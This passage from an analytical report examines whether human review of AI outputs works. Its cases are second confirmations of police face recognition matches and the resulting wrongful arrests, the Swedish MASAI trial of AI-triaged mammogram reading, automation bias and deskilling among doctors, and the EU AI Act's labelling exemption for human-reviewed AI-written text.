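Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs, so an average match may be easier to judge. But they also used sharp, frontal photos and hid the algorithm's verdict, while a detective usually has a blurry camera image and knows the verdict.

### Why two reviewers may count as little more than one

Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If a second reviewer independently makes mistakes at the same rate, both confirm 9% of false matches. If the second reviewer instead confirms 70% of the false matches the first confirmed, 21% get through. The second review still stops some errors, but more than twice as many innocent people remain suspects as when the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

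Hiding the first verdict would remedy deference, but deference may not fully explain the 70%. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same" label raised wrong confirmations only from 19% to 25%. A senior colleague's signature may influence people more than a label in a survey, but a 6-point effect would not turn 30% into 70%.

Two reviewers can make the same mistakes because some faces look so alike, even if neither reviewer knows what the other thinks. Suppose that, of 300 false matches, 100 are near-doubles that any reviewer would confirm 80% of the time, and the other 200 are easier cases that any reviewer would confirm only 5% of the time. On average, the first reviewer confirms 80 near-doubles and 10 others, or 30% of the total. The second, working blind, confirms 80% of those 80 and 5% of those 10, for an average of 64.5. That is 21.5% of the original 300, about the same as with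 the deferential reviewer.

These shares are invented, but two people can indeed struggle with the same faces. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of people who matched faces together did no better than the better of the two, or worse than independent errors would predict. Hiding the first verdict from the second person takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot help either of them see a difference that the photos don't show.

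Checking a different kind of evidence can clear more wrongly matched people than a second look at the photos. Suppose an officer checks alibis and, through poor work, fails to clear 30% of innocent people. Whether someone was at work that day has nothing to do with how much they resemble the thief, so the officer would clear near-doubles as often as anyone else. Of the 90 wrongly confirmed people, 27 would remain under suspicion. That is 9% of the original 300, a rate that a second look at the photos would achieve only if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

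A second reviewer also rejects some true matches. If two independent reviewers each recognise 67% of them, both confirm only 45%. The police can still treat a rejected match as a lead and follow it up with other evidence, which limits the loss.

### Arrests after somebody confirmed the match

In the best-known failure, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), a trained image examiner working for the state of Michigan had picked him from hundreds of photos that the software returned. She later testified that she had "loved" how his facial hair, lips and cheeks matched those of the man in the video. The state police said that they rely on investigators to corroborate such leads, but nobody had corroborated this one before the arrest. The same was true of every other wrongful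 arrest that the Post found.

The newspaper reviewed records from 23 American police departments that kept detailed enough records. Fifteen had arrested people the software had picked out, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these departments had internal rules requiring such evidence. The figure counts departments that skipped this check, and some of the people they arrested may have been guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people this way, one of whom pleaded guilty to theft.

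The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, and Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union counted fourteen in 2026. Nobody knows the true number, because police rarely disclose that they used face recognition. The table lists what the police ignored or never checked in some of these cases.

| Person arrested | Place and year | Evidence that police ignored or did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene, which pointed to someone else |
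| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His tattooed arms, which the suspect did not have |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on a Maryland warrant, 2021 | Posts that placed her in Oklahoma, and a name on a fraudulent cheque |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Her pregnancy, then in its eighth month |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | His bank account and the time of his transaction |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | His height and weight, about 20 cm and 32 kg above the suspect's |

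Several of these people had more than one confirmation against them. In Kimberlee Williams's case, someone on an email list for investigators ran an image from a bank's camera through face recognition and sent back her name. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photos and thought Williams and the woman on camera looked alike. The apparent agreement among three police forces rested on a single search, and Williams spent six months in jail.

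A witness's identification can be just as dependent on the software. Detectives in St. Louis ran a facial recognition search for a man who had attacked a security guard. The image was blurry, and a hood and surgical mask hid half the man's face. The detectives put one of the results, Christopher Gatlin, in a photo line-up for the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. The guard first pointed to another man and settled on Gatlin only after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024.

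Even in an honest line-up, a witness who picks the software's match may only be confirming a resemblance, because the software chose that person for looking like the culprit. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

Vernau's case shows that checking face matches cannot prevent every wrongful arrest. The software correctly matched Vernau to the man on the bank's video, but he was a customer cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. Two careful reviewers would have confirmed the match, and he would still have been wrongly arrested.

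Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames lax police work as well as automation bias. The table supports that view, since an officer could check a suspect's height without understanding face recognition. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a high-confidence match gives an officer a reason to stop investigating.

Detroit changed its rules when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024. Officers there may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana state law has a similar protection.

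### Should the police be exempt?

The exemption reflects pressure from governments. The Council of the EU (2022), where member states negotiate, listed Article 14(5) among the provisions that directly affect police and justice. Eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Council then amended the draft's law enforcement rules to account for the special nature of police work. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, objected that the Council's text exempted police and migration authorities from requirements for high-risk systems.

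The police's best argument against requiring a second confirmation is urgency. If a camera picks up a wanted attacker in a railway station, the suspect may be gone before a second qualified officer has looked at the match. Border guards also work quickly, and Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, but Article 14(5) doesn't cover most passport checks because they are verification. In the station case, a national duty desk could confirm matches for every local force, since the recital already allows the second person to work for another organisation. A law could also let police act on one confirmation in an emergency and require the second soon afterwards, much as Article 26(10) gives them 48 hours to request authorisation.

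Few of the documented mistakes were made in a hurry. Police arrested Gatlin eight months after the attack and Kimberlee Williams about a year and a half after the withdrawals, so a second person would have had plenty of time to check each match.

Staffing is a weaker argument against requiring a second person, at least for searches of recorded images. Tracol reports that Austrian police used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects. A second officer spending ten minutes on each identification would have needed about 14 hours in total. New York's police reportedly made 22,000 searches in four years, and ten minutes on each would have taken about half of one full-time employee's time. Live scanning of crowds could produce many more matches, and a small force may have nobody with the right training on a night shift.

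Some police and prosecutors would rather rely on officers' judgment. The local prosecutor in Florence told the Post that "we have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods." But the passport officers' results show that common sense is unreliable for matching unfamiliar faces.

Critics reply that the exemption removes the check where an error does the most harm. Police can lock up a person they misidentify, whereas a shop can throw them out. Recital 59 of the Act acknowledges that police use of AI involves a marked imbalance of power and can lead to arrest or loss of liberty. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter from civil society groups, argued that AI deepens that imbalance.

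The reply is right about the stakes, but it rests on the assumption that a second look at the same two photos protects people well. If lookalikes cause most of the false matches that get past the first reviewer, the second check adds less protection than either critics of the police exemption or legislatures that keep the rule expect. Detroit's rule would do more for people like Robert Williams, because it requires officers to look for evidence other than a resemblance. EU states could adopt it too, since Article 26(10) lets them pass stricter laws on searches of recorded images.

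## Breast screening where AI decides how many doctors look

Breast screening programmes had two people check each case long before the AI Act required it for face matches. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because a single reader misses more cancers. Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, although the vast majority of scans are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second doctor. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that a well-placed human review checkpoint can save labour without making decisions worse.

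### How a score chose one reader or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every one and a half to two years. One radiologist reads each scan and either clears it or proposes recalling the woman for further tests. A second radiologist then reads it. In Skåne, the region that ran the trial, the second reader sees the first one's assessment, so their mistakes are not independent. Readers can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

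The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After each X-ray, a computer randomly assigned the scan to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The radiologists knew which group a scan belonged to, but the women did not. Before a session, each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

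In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10, with settings meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score. The score determined how many people read the scan and what help they got.

| Score | Readers | What the software showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist | The score, and marks on suspicious spots |
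| 10 | Two radiologists | The score and marks, with a flag on the riskiest 1% of all scans |

The radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but they read each scan without the AI's marks before turning them on, which gave them a chance to form their own view of the image. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read alone. If the software failed, two people read the scan as usual.

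### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, false alarms and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
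|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 fewer readings amount to about 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

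The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove a benefit. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive. If single reading had missed dangerous tumours, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, only just inside the limit. The 12% reduction reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* could easily be chance. The trial shows that the AI-supported method is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

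The last row of the table has a similar weakness, because it would also rise if the extra cancers were harmless ones. The details are fairly reassuring. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to stay harmless, was three in each group. However, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*

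### What the trial leaves open

A doctor still read every scan, so the trial did not test software that clears women by itself. Results from the first 80,000 participants show why a health service might want such software. In the AI group, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, which is about one cancer for every 5,000 scans, or 100 hours of reading.

But those six are only the cancers that a single radiologist found after seeing a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, suggests that the AI is much more likely to give high scores to cancers that doctors also see. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore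 have gone to a single reader. Many were probably invisible on the earlier scan, since Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs there.

Human review also prevented many false alarms. The software gave 3,800 women in the AI group the top score, but the radiologists recalled 1,110 women in total, including some with lower scores. Although the radiologists had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, they recalled only 39% of these women, so they did not just follow the software.

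The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the score, the marks or the choice of readers. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which other ways of adding AI raised cancer detection by only 4–5%.

All of the trial's scans came from one type of X-ray machine, one AI product and one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Results from other countries suggest that the gains are not limited to Skåne. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after screening began using AI, with fewer false alarms. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so differences between the groups of women may explain part of the increase.

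### Why selective review can beat reviewing everything

An invented example shows what a risk score can add to a checkpoint. Suppose software gives yes-or-no answers in 10,000 cases, and a risk score marks 1,000 of them as high-risk. The software is wrong in 30% of the high-risk cases and 1% of the others. The reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong answers and wrongly overturns 5% of the correct ones. The table applies the error formula to each group.

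| Group | Errors without review | Errors if the reviewer checks the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-risk cases | 300 | 215 |
| 9,000 low-risk cases | 90 | about 500 |
| All 10,000 cases | 390 | about 715 |

Reviewing everything nearly doubles the number of errors, because in the low-risk group the reviewer makes about 445 correct answers wrong while fixing 36 wrong ones. The office gets its best result by reviewing only the high-risk group, which takes a tenth of the work and leaves 305 errors, 215 in the high-risk group and 90 in the low-risk group.

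This depends on the score finding the risky cases. If it picked 1,000 cases at random, they would contain about 39 errors. The reviewer would correct 16 of them but change 48 correct answers to wrong ones, raising the total number of errors from 390 to about 422. This reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one, so review helps only if more than one in nine of the referred answers is wrong. The score would therefore have to include at least 112 of the 390 errors in the 1,000 cases it refers.

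Among the first 80,000 participants in MASAI, 7% of scans in the AI group received the top score, and those scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers that doctors found in that group. About one in 14 of the top-scoring scans showed cancer, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. The score ranked scans by the risk of cancer, not the risk of a software mistake, but a second doctor can only catch an overlooked cancer in a scan that contains one.

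In the example, the 90 errors in the low-risk group go uncorrected because nobody reviews those cases. The Swedish design avoids this by having at least one radiologist read every scan. This doesn't cause the damage shown in the table because radiologists usually clear healthy women correctly, with or without software. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the doctors correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

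### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

A reader who knows the score may also trust it too much. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists and a pretend AI system. For each of 50 mammograms, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose.

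| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was correct | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is the catch rate, and 100% minus the middle column is the wrongful-override rate. Inexperienced radiologists were about as likely to spoil a correct suggestion as to fix a wrong one, at 20% each. Very experienced ones were about 2.6 times as likely to fix a wrong suggestion as to spoil a correct one. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, as in the set of 40, that ratio must be above 2.3 for a reviewer to do better than the software alone. Only the very experienced group exceeded 2.3, by a small margin.

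The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. Real screening software would not stay in use if it were wrong three times in ten, and no patient depended on the answers in the experiment. A wrong BI-RADS category is not always a missed cancer. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so the study did not measure how well they would have rated, without AI, the 12 scans that came with misleading suggestions. Some of the drop may come from those scans being harder.

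Later studies support the main finding but differ on how much experience protects readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment with radiologists. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the images for less time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging blood vessels. False alarms from the software cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

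The eye-tracking result bears most directly on the Swedish design, because a low score implicitly suggests that nothing is there. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to use this influence. They expected doctors to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk. They concluded that the scores had caused no harmful bias, since false alarms did not increase. That is good evidence that high scores did not make doctors overcautious, but weak evidence on whether low scores made them careless. The later figures on interval cancers, which are a better test of carelessness, showed no increase. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once doctors believe the software is safe.

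### Doctors who may lose their unaided skill

A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes only if they can still do the task without it. The evidence on whether doctors lose this ability comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

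Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting precancerous growths in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the software on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%, which was no improvement on the doctors' unaided rate before it was introduced.

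If the drop is real, it also casts doubt on earlier trials that found a benefit from AI. Those trials compared examinations with and without the software, and doctors who were used to it may have done worse than normal on the days without it.

The study was not randomised, however, and the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months. Rates fell most at the centres that had the best rates at the start, which could partly be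 a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, counting those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

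| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the before-to-after change excluded a drop as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured slightly different things. The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

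The studies also differed in whether doctors could expect to use the software again. Those in Poland worked with it on some days and without it on others, whereas those in Norway had to give it up entirely. Doctors who will have the software back tomorrow may search less thoroughly today than doctors who know it is gone. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, but it would be no better for the patient.

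Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their study, describe it as a source of hypotheses. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the software off. A screening programme could do this easily by hiding the software's score on a random sample of scans. The results would show whether radiologists still find the cancers that the software misses, which the override rate cannot show.

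### Medical AI under the AI Act

Most diagnostic AI will be high-risk through the product route. EU law treats software meant to help diagnose disease as a medical device, and the Medical Device Regulation generally puts it in a class that needs a certificate from an outside body. That regulation is listed in Annex I, so such software meets both conditions. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it from 2 August 2028, eight months later than to credit scoring or recruitment. A few health uses, such as systems that decide which emergency patients doctors see first, fall under Annex III instead and have the earlier date.

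Medical device law already applies in full. It requires manufacturers to show clinical evidence, manage risks and monitor the device after sale, but it has no general equivalent to Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. To limit duplication, the AI Act lets manufacturers keep a single set of technical documents, and the body that certifies the device also checks the AI requirements. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where sector law governs, as has since happened with machinery. If the legislators agree, most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical AI.

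Article 14 does not specify how many doctors must read a scan. A programme may let an AI score decide the number, provided that the people in charge can understand the score and override it. The Swedish radiologists could override a low score by sending the scan to a consensus meeting. The rule that only experienced radiologists read alone is a practical example of the competence requirement in Article 26(2), and the results of Dratsch and colleagues support the rule.

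Software that cleared low-risk scans alone would face a further obstacle under the GDPR. If sending a woman home without a doctor having looked at her scan counts as a decision with effects similarly significant to legal ones, it would be a solely automated decision. Because it uses health data, the clinic would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards in either case. Keeping one reader per scan avoids this question as long as the reader actually examines the scan.

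The AI Act entitles patients to less information than borrowers or job applicants. Its rights to notice and explanation cover only the uses listed in Annex III, so a woman whose mammogram gets a score of 3 has neither right under the Act. The Swedish researchers described the trial in the invitation letters and let women opt out, which 172 of 106,106 did.

The Act's exemption for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly, and developers of screening AI update their models often. The Norwegian study compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers. Authorities will have to decide whether an update like that is a significant change.

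## AI-written text that escapes labelling after human review

Under Article 50(4), a publisher must disclose that AI wrote or altered a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for a publication, including its human review. By contrast, a bank that uses a high-risk scoring system must tell applicants about it even if a clerk is involved.

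The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, and they appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the duty but are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the article means.

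### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty falls on the deployer, which is normally the publishing company and not the individual journalist. The Commission interprets the duty broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council, a listed company's report to investors and a weather service's storm warning on social media.

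The labelling rule does not cover an AI-written fantasy novel, a company's internal newsletter or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. It also does not cover advertisements, unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. People who post AI text purely in their private lives don't have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from a health blog does.

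### What counts as review

The exemption has two conditions, and a publisher must meet both. The first is human review or editorial control, which the European Commission defines separately:

- Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check the facts.
- Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice.

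Human review depends on the reviewer's knowledge, while editorial control depends on authority. Article 26(2) requires anyone who oversees a high-risk system to have both, but either is enough for published text. Read literally, the definition of human review would cover a doctor who checks every fact in an article but cannot stop its publication.

For the labelling exemption, the Commission does not count spelling and grammar checks, review by software, quick approval without real engagement, or an editorial policy that nobody applies. The exemption also lapses if AI substantively changes the text after the reviewer approves it.

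The second condition is that a person or an organisation holds editorial responsibility. Their identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice. The condition gives a publisher a reason to listen to the doctor, because the publisher is responsible if it publishes an error that the doctor pointed out.

The exemption also applies outside the press. In the Commission's examples, a public official approves an AI-written safety warning, and compliance staff review a listed company's sustainability report.

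### One article in four workflows

Suppose an AI system drafts an article about a measles outbreak, with advice on who should get vaccinated. The draft contains one error, the wrong minimum interval between two vaccine doses. The table shows how the guidelines apply to four ways of publishing the draft.

| Workflow | Did a person examine the substance? | Does someone hold editorial responsibility? | Label |
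|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI system checks the facts, and an editor corrects the grammar | No | Yes | Required |
| A health editor checks every claim against official advice and approves the article | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| The health editor does the same, and AI then shortens the article for the publisher's app | Not in the short version | Yes | Required in the app |
| A doctor checks every claim for a website that nobody takes legal responsibility for | Yes | No | Required |

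The exemption depends on the process, not on whether it catches errors. In the first workflow, the second AI system may well spot the wrong interval, but the article still needs a label. In the second workflow, the health editor may miss it, and the article is then published with a medical error and no label.

The third workflow is probably the easiest to get into by accident, because publishers can automate summaries, translations and headlines after an editor has finished. It is also unclear how large a change must be to count as substantive. Removing a stray comma would not count, and condensing four paragraphs about doses into one surely would. A new headline is harder to classify because it adds only a few words, but "One dose is enough" could mislead more readers than anything in the article below it. The publisher can keep the exemption by having the editor check the summary or headline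 too.

### How the Code of Practice dropped records of each review

Nobody can tell from a finished article whether a person checked it, so the exemption depends on evidence that the publisher holds. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted, sets out what evidence to keep. Signing is voluntary, but publishers that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed it as adequate.

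The experts asked for less with each version of the code. The table compares the first draft, which the European Commission published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati dallintelligenza* (2025), with the second draft of March 2026 and the final text of June 2026.

| What a publisher needed to rely on the exemption | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
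|---|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An overview of the procedures and staff for review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal documentation demonstrating that the texts had undergone review | Yes | Yes | No |
| The date of review and approval | Yes | No | No |
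| A reference to the approved version | Yes | No | No |

Under the final Code, publishers should have a policy and a responsible person, but they need not document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law can apply their existing procedures.

In *EU AI Act* (2025), the law firm Cooley complained of heavy paperwork and understood the first draft to require logs that identify the human reviewer. The draft asked only for the identity of the person with editorial responsibility, who could be a chief editor who had never opened the article, so even the strictest version would not have shown who checked the facts.

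The European Commission explained in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) that the changes gave signatories more flexibility and a lighter compliance burden. The experts had received written feedback from hundreds of participants and observers.

### What a record would cost and what it would prove

Documenting a review takes much less time than doing it. If a newsroom publishes 40 AI-drafted articles a day and a proper fact-check takes 30 minutes per article, review takes 20 hours a day. If an editor spends one minute per article recording the reviewer, the time and the approved version, that adds 40 minutes, or about 3%. Publishing software could probably record most of this automatically.

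Press freedom is a better argument against mandatory records. An authority with the right to inspect them could find out who edited which article, and some governments would misuse that information. Under the final Code, the rules on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

However, this argument does not apply to an insurer that publishes AI-written health advice. The final Code already treats media companies separately, so the experts could have kept the record-keeping requirement for everyone else.

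A record would not prove that anyone had thought about the text, because careless and careful editors leave the same entry. But comparing the published article with the approved version would reveal any change after sign-off, which is how the third workflow loses its exemption. Approval times would also show that an editor who cleared 40 articles in ten minutes had not checked their facts. The record proposed in the first draft included the approved version but only the date of approval, so it would have helped more with late changes than with rushed reviews.

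An authority can still draw some conclusions from the final Code's overview of staff. If a website publishes 200 AI-drafted articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, they have less than five minutes per article. If each article took 30 minutes to check, they could check only 32 a day.

The authority would first need to know how many articles AI had drafted. Article 50(2) could help because it requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a way that machines can detect. Providers that sign the European Commission's Code must put an invisible watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), although, according to the Code, these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long texts. A watermark can suggest that AI wrote an article, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it.

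Under the guidelines, an editorial policy alone does not qualify a publisher for the exemption. But the European Commission expects authorities to concentrate on whether signatories have implemented the Code, and for most signatories the Code's measure on review is a policy. Publishers that have not signed must explain how they comply, should compare their measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. A publisher with a good policy but careless reviewers is therefore less likely to attract the authorities' attention if it has signed.

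### Why review does not exempt deep fakes

Article 50(4) has a stricter rule for deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. A company must label them even if editors have approved them. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the company must still disclose it but can do so less prominently, for example in a film's opening credits.

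If the measles article came with a realistic AI-generated photo of the health minister getting vaccinated, the health editor's check would exempt the article from labelling but not the photo. This makes sense because an editor can correct a wrong sentence about vaccine doses, while the photo would still show something that never happened even if the editor approved it. AI text can also invent events, such as a quote from the minister, but a fact-check should remove it.

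Labelling an illegal deep fake does not make it lawful. The European Commission notes that misleading advertising and intimate images made without consent remain illegal even when labelled.

### When a chatbot's answer counts as a person's

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty covers chatbots and AI agents that write to others on a user's behalf. It applies to the provider that develops the system, while the labelling duty for text applies to the company that uses it.

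Here too, a person's involvement can remove the duty, but only if that person delivers the answer. Suppose the news site offers a chat service for questions about measles:

- If a chatbot answers and a nurse watches 20 conversations at once, ready to step in, readers must be told about the AI.
- If the nurse reads the AI's suggested answer, corrects it and sends it, readers are talking to the nurse and need no notice.
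- If the chatbot handles simple questions and the nurse takes the difficult ones, the notice must cover the chatbot's answers.

The European Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human intervention to avoid the notice. In Baum and Laux's terms, the exemption requires a gate, not just a switch. The human must have "properly reviewed" the answer, but the Commission does not explain what this involves, though it does for published text. A nurse who sends 200 suggested answers an hour, or one every 18 seconds, might claim the exemption, and patients would believe they were getting a nurse's judgment.

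### Who has signed and who enforces the rules

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for deployers, which contains the rules on human review, had 219, and 56 organisations had signed both.

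The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and many advertising agencies and consultancies. The news outlets among them appear to be mostly Lithuanian and Greek, such as Delfi and Dimokratia. The large news agencies AFP, dpa and Reuters are not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence of how they use AI, because media companies may rely on their own editorial standards to claim the exemption, and so have less to gain from signing.

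National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its AI Office is responsible only in certain cases, such as systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies, so a publisher with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000.

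Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, but readers will rarely have a reason, because they usually can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person, written by AI and reviewed carefully or carelessly, or published by someone who ignores the law. Jones Walker points out that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label anything. Useful complaints about missing reviews will probably come from employees, or from readers who notice an error that a fact-check would have caught, such as a source that does not exist.

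### Whether review protects readers better than a label

The exemption assumes that a reader is at least as well off with a reviewed article as with a labelled one. Whether this is true depends on the reviewer's catch rate, *d*, and the share of readers, *p*, who protect themselves when they see a label, for instance by checking the advice elsewhere.

Suppose that 20 of 100 AI-drafted health articles contain a harmful error, that each article has the same number of readers, and that reviewers add no errors of their own. If labels keep a share *p* of readers from being misled, labels without review leave the equivalent of 20(1 − *p*) articles that mislead all their readers. If reviewers correct a share *d* of the flawed articles, review without labels leaves 20(1 − *d*) such articles. Review therefore protects readers better whenever *d* is larger than *p*.

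| What the publisher does | Misleading articles if a quarter of readers heed a label |
|---|---|
| Label only | 15 |
| Careful review (catch rate 60%), no label | 8 |
| Rushed review (catch rate 10%), no label | 18 |
| Careful review and a label | 6 |

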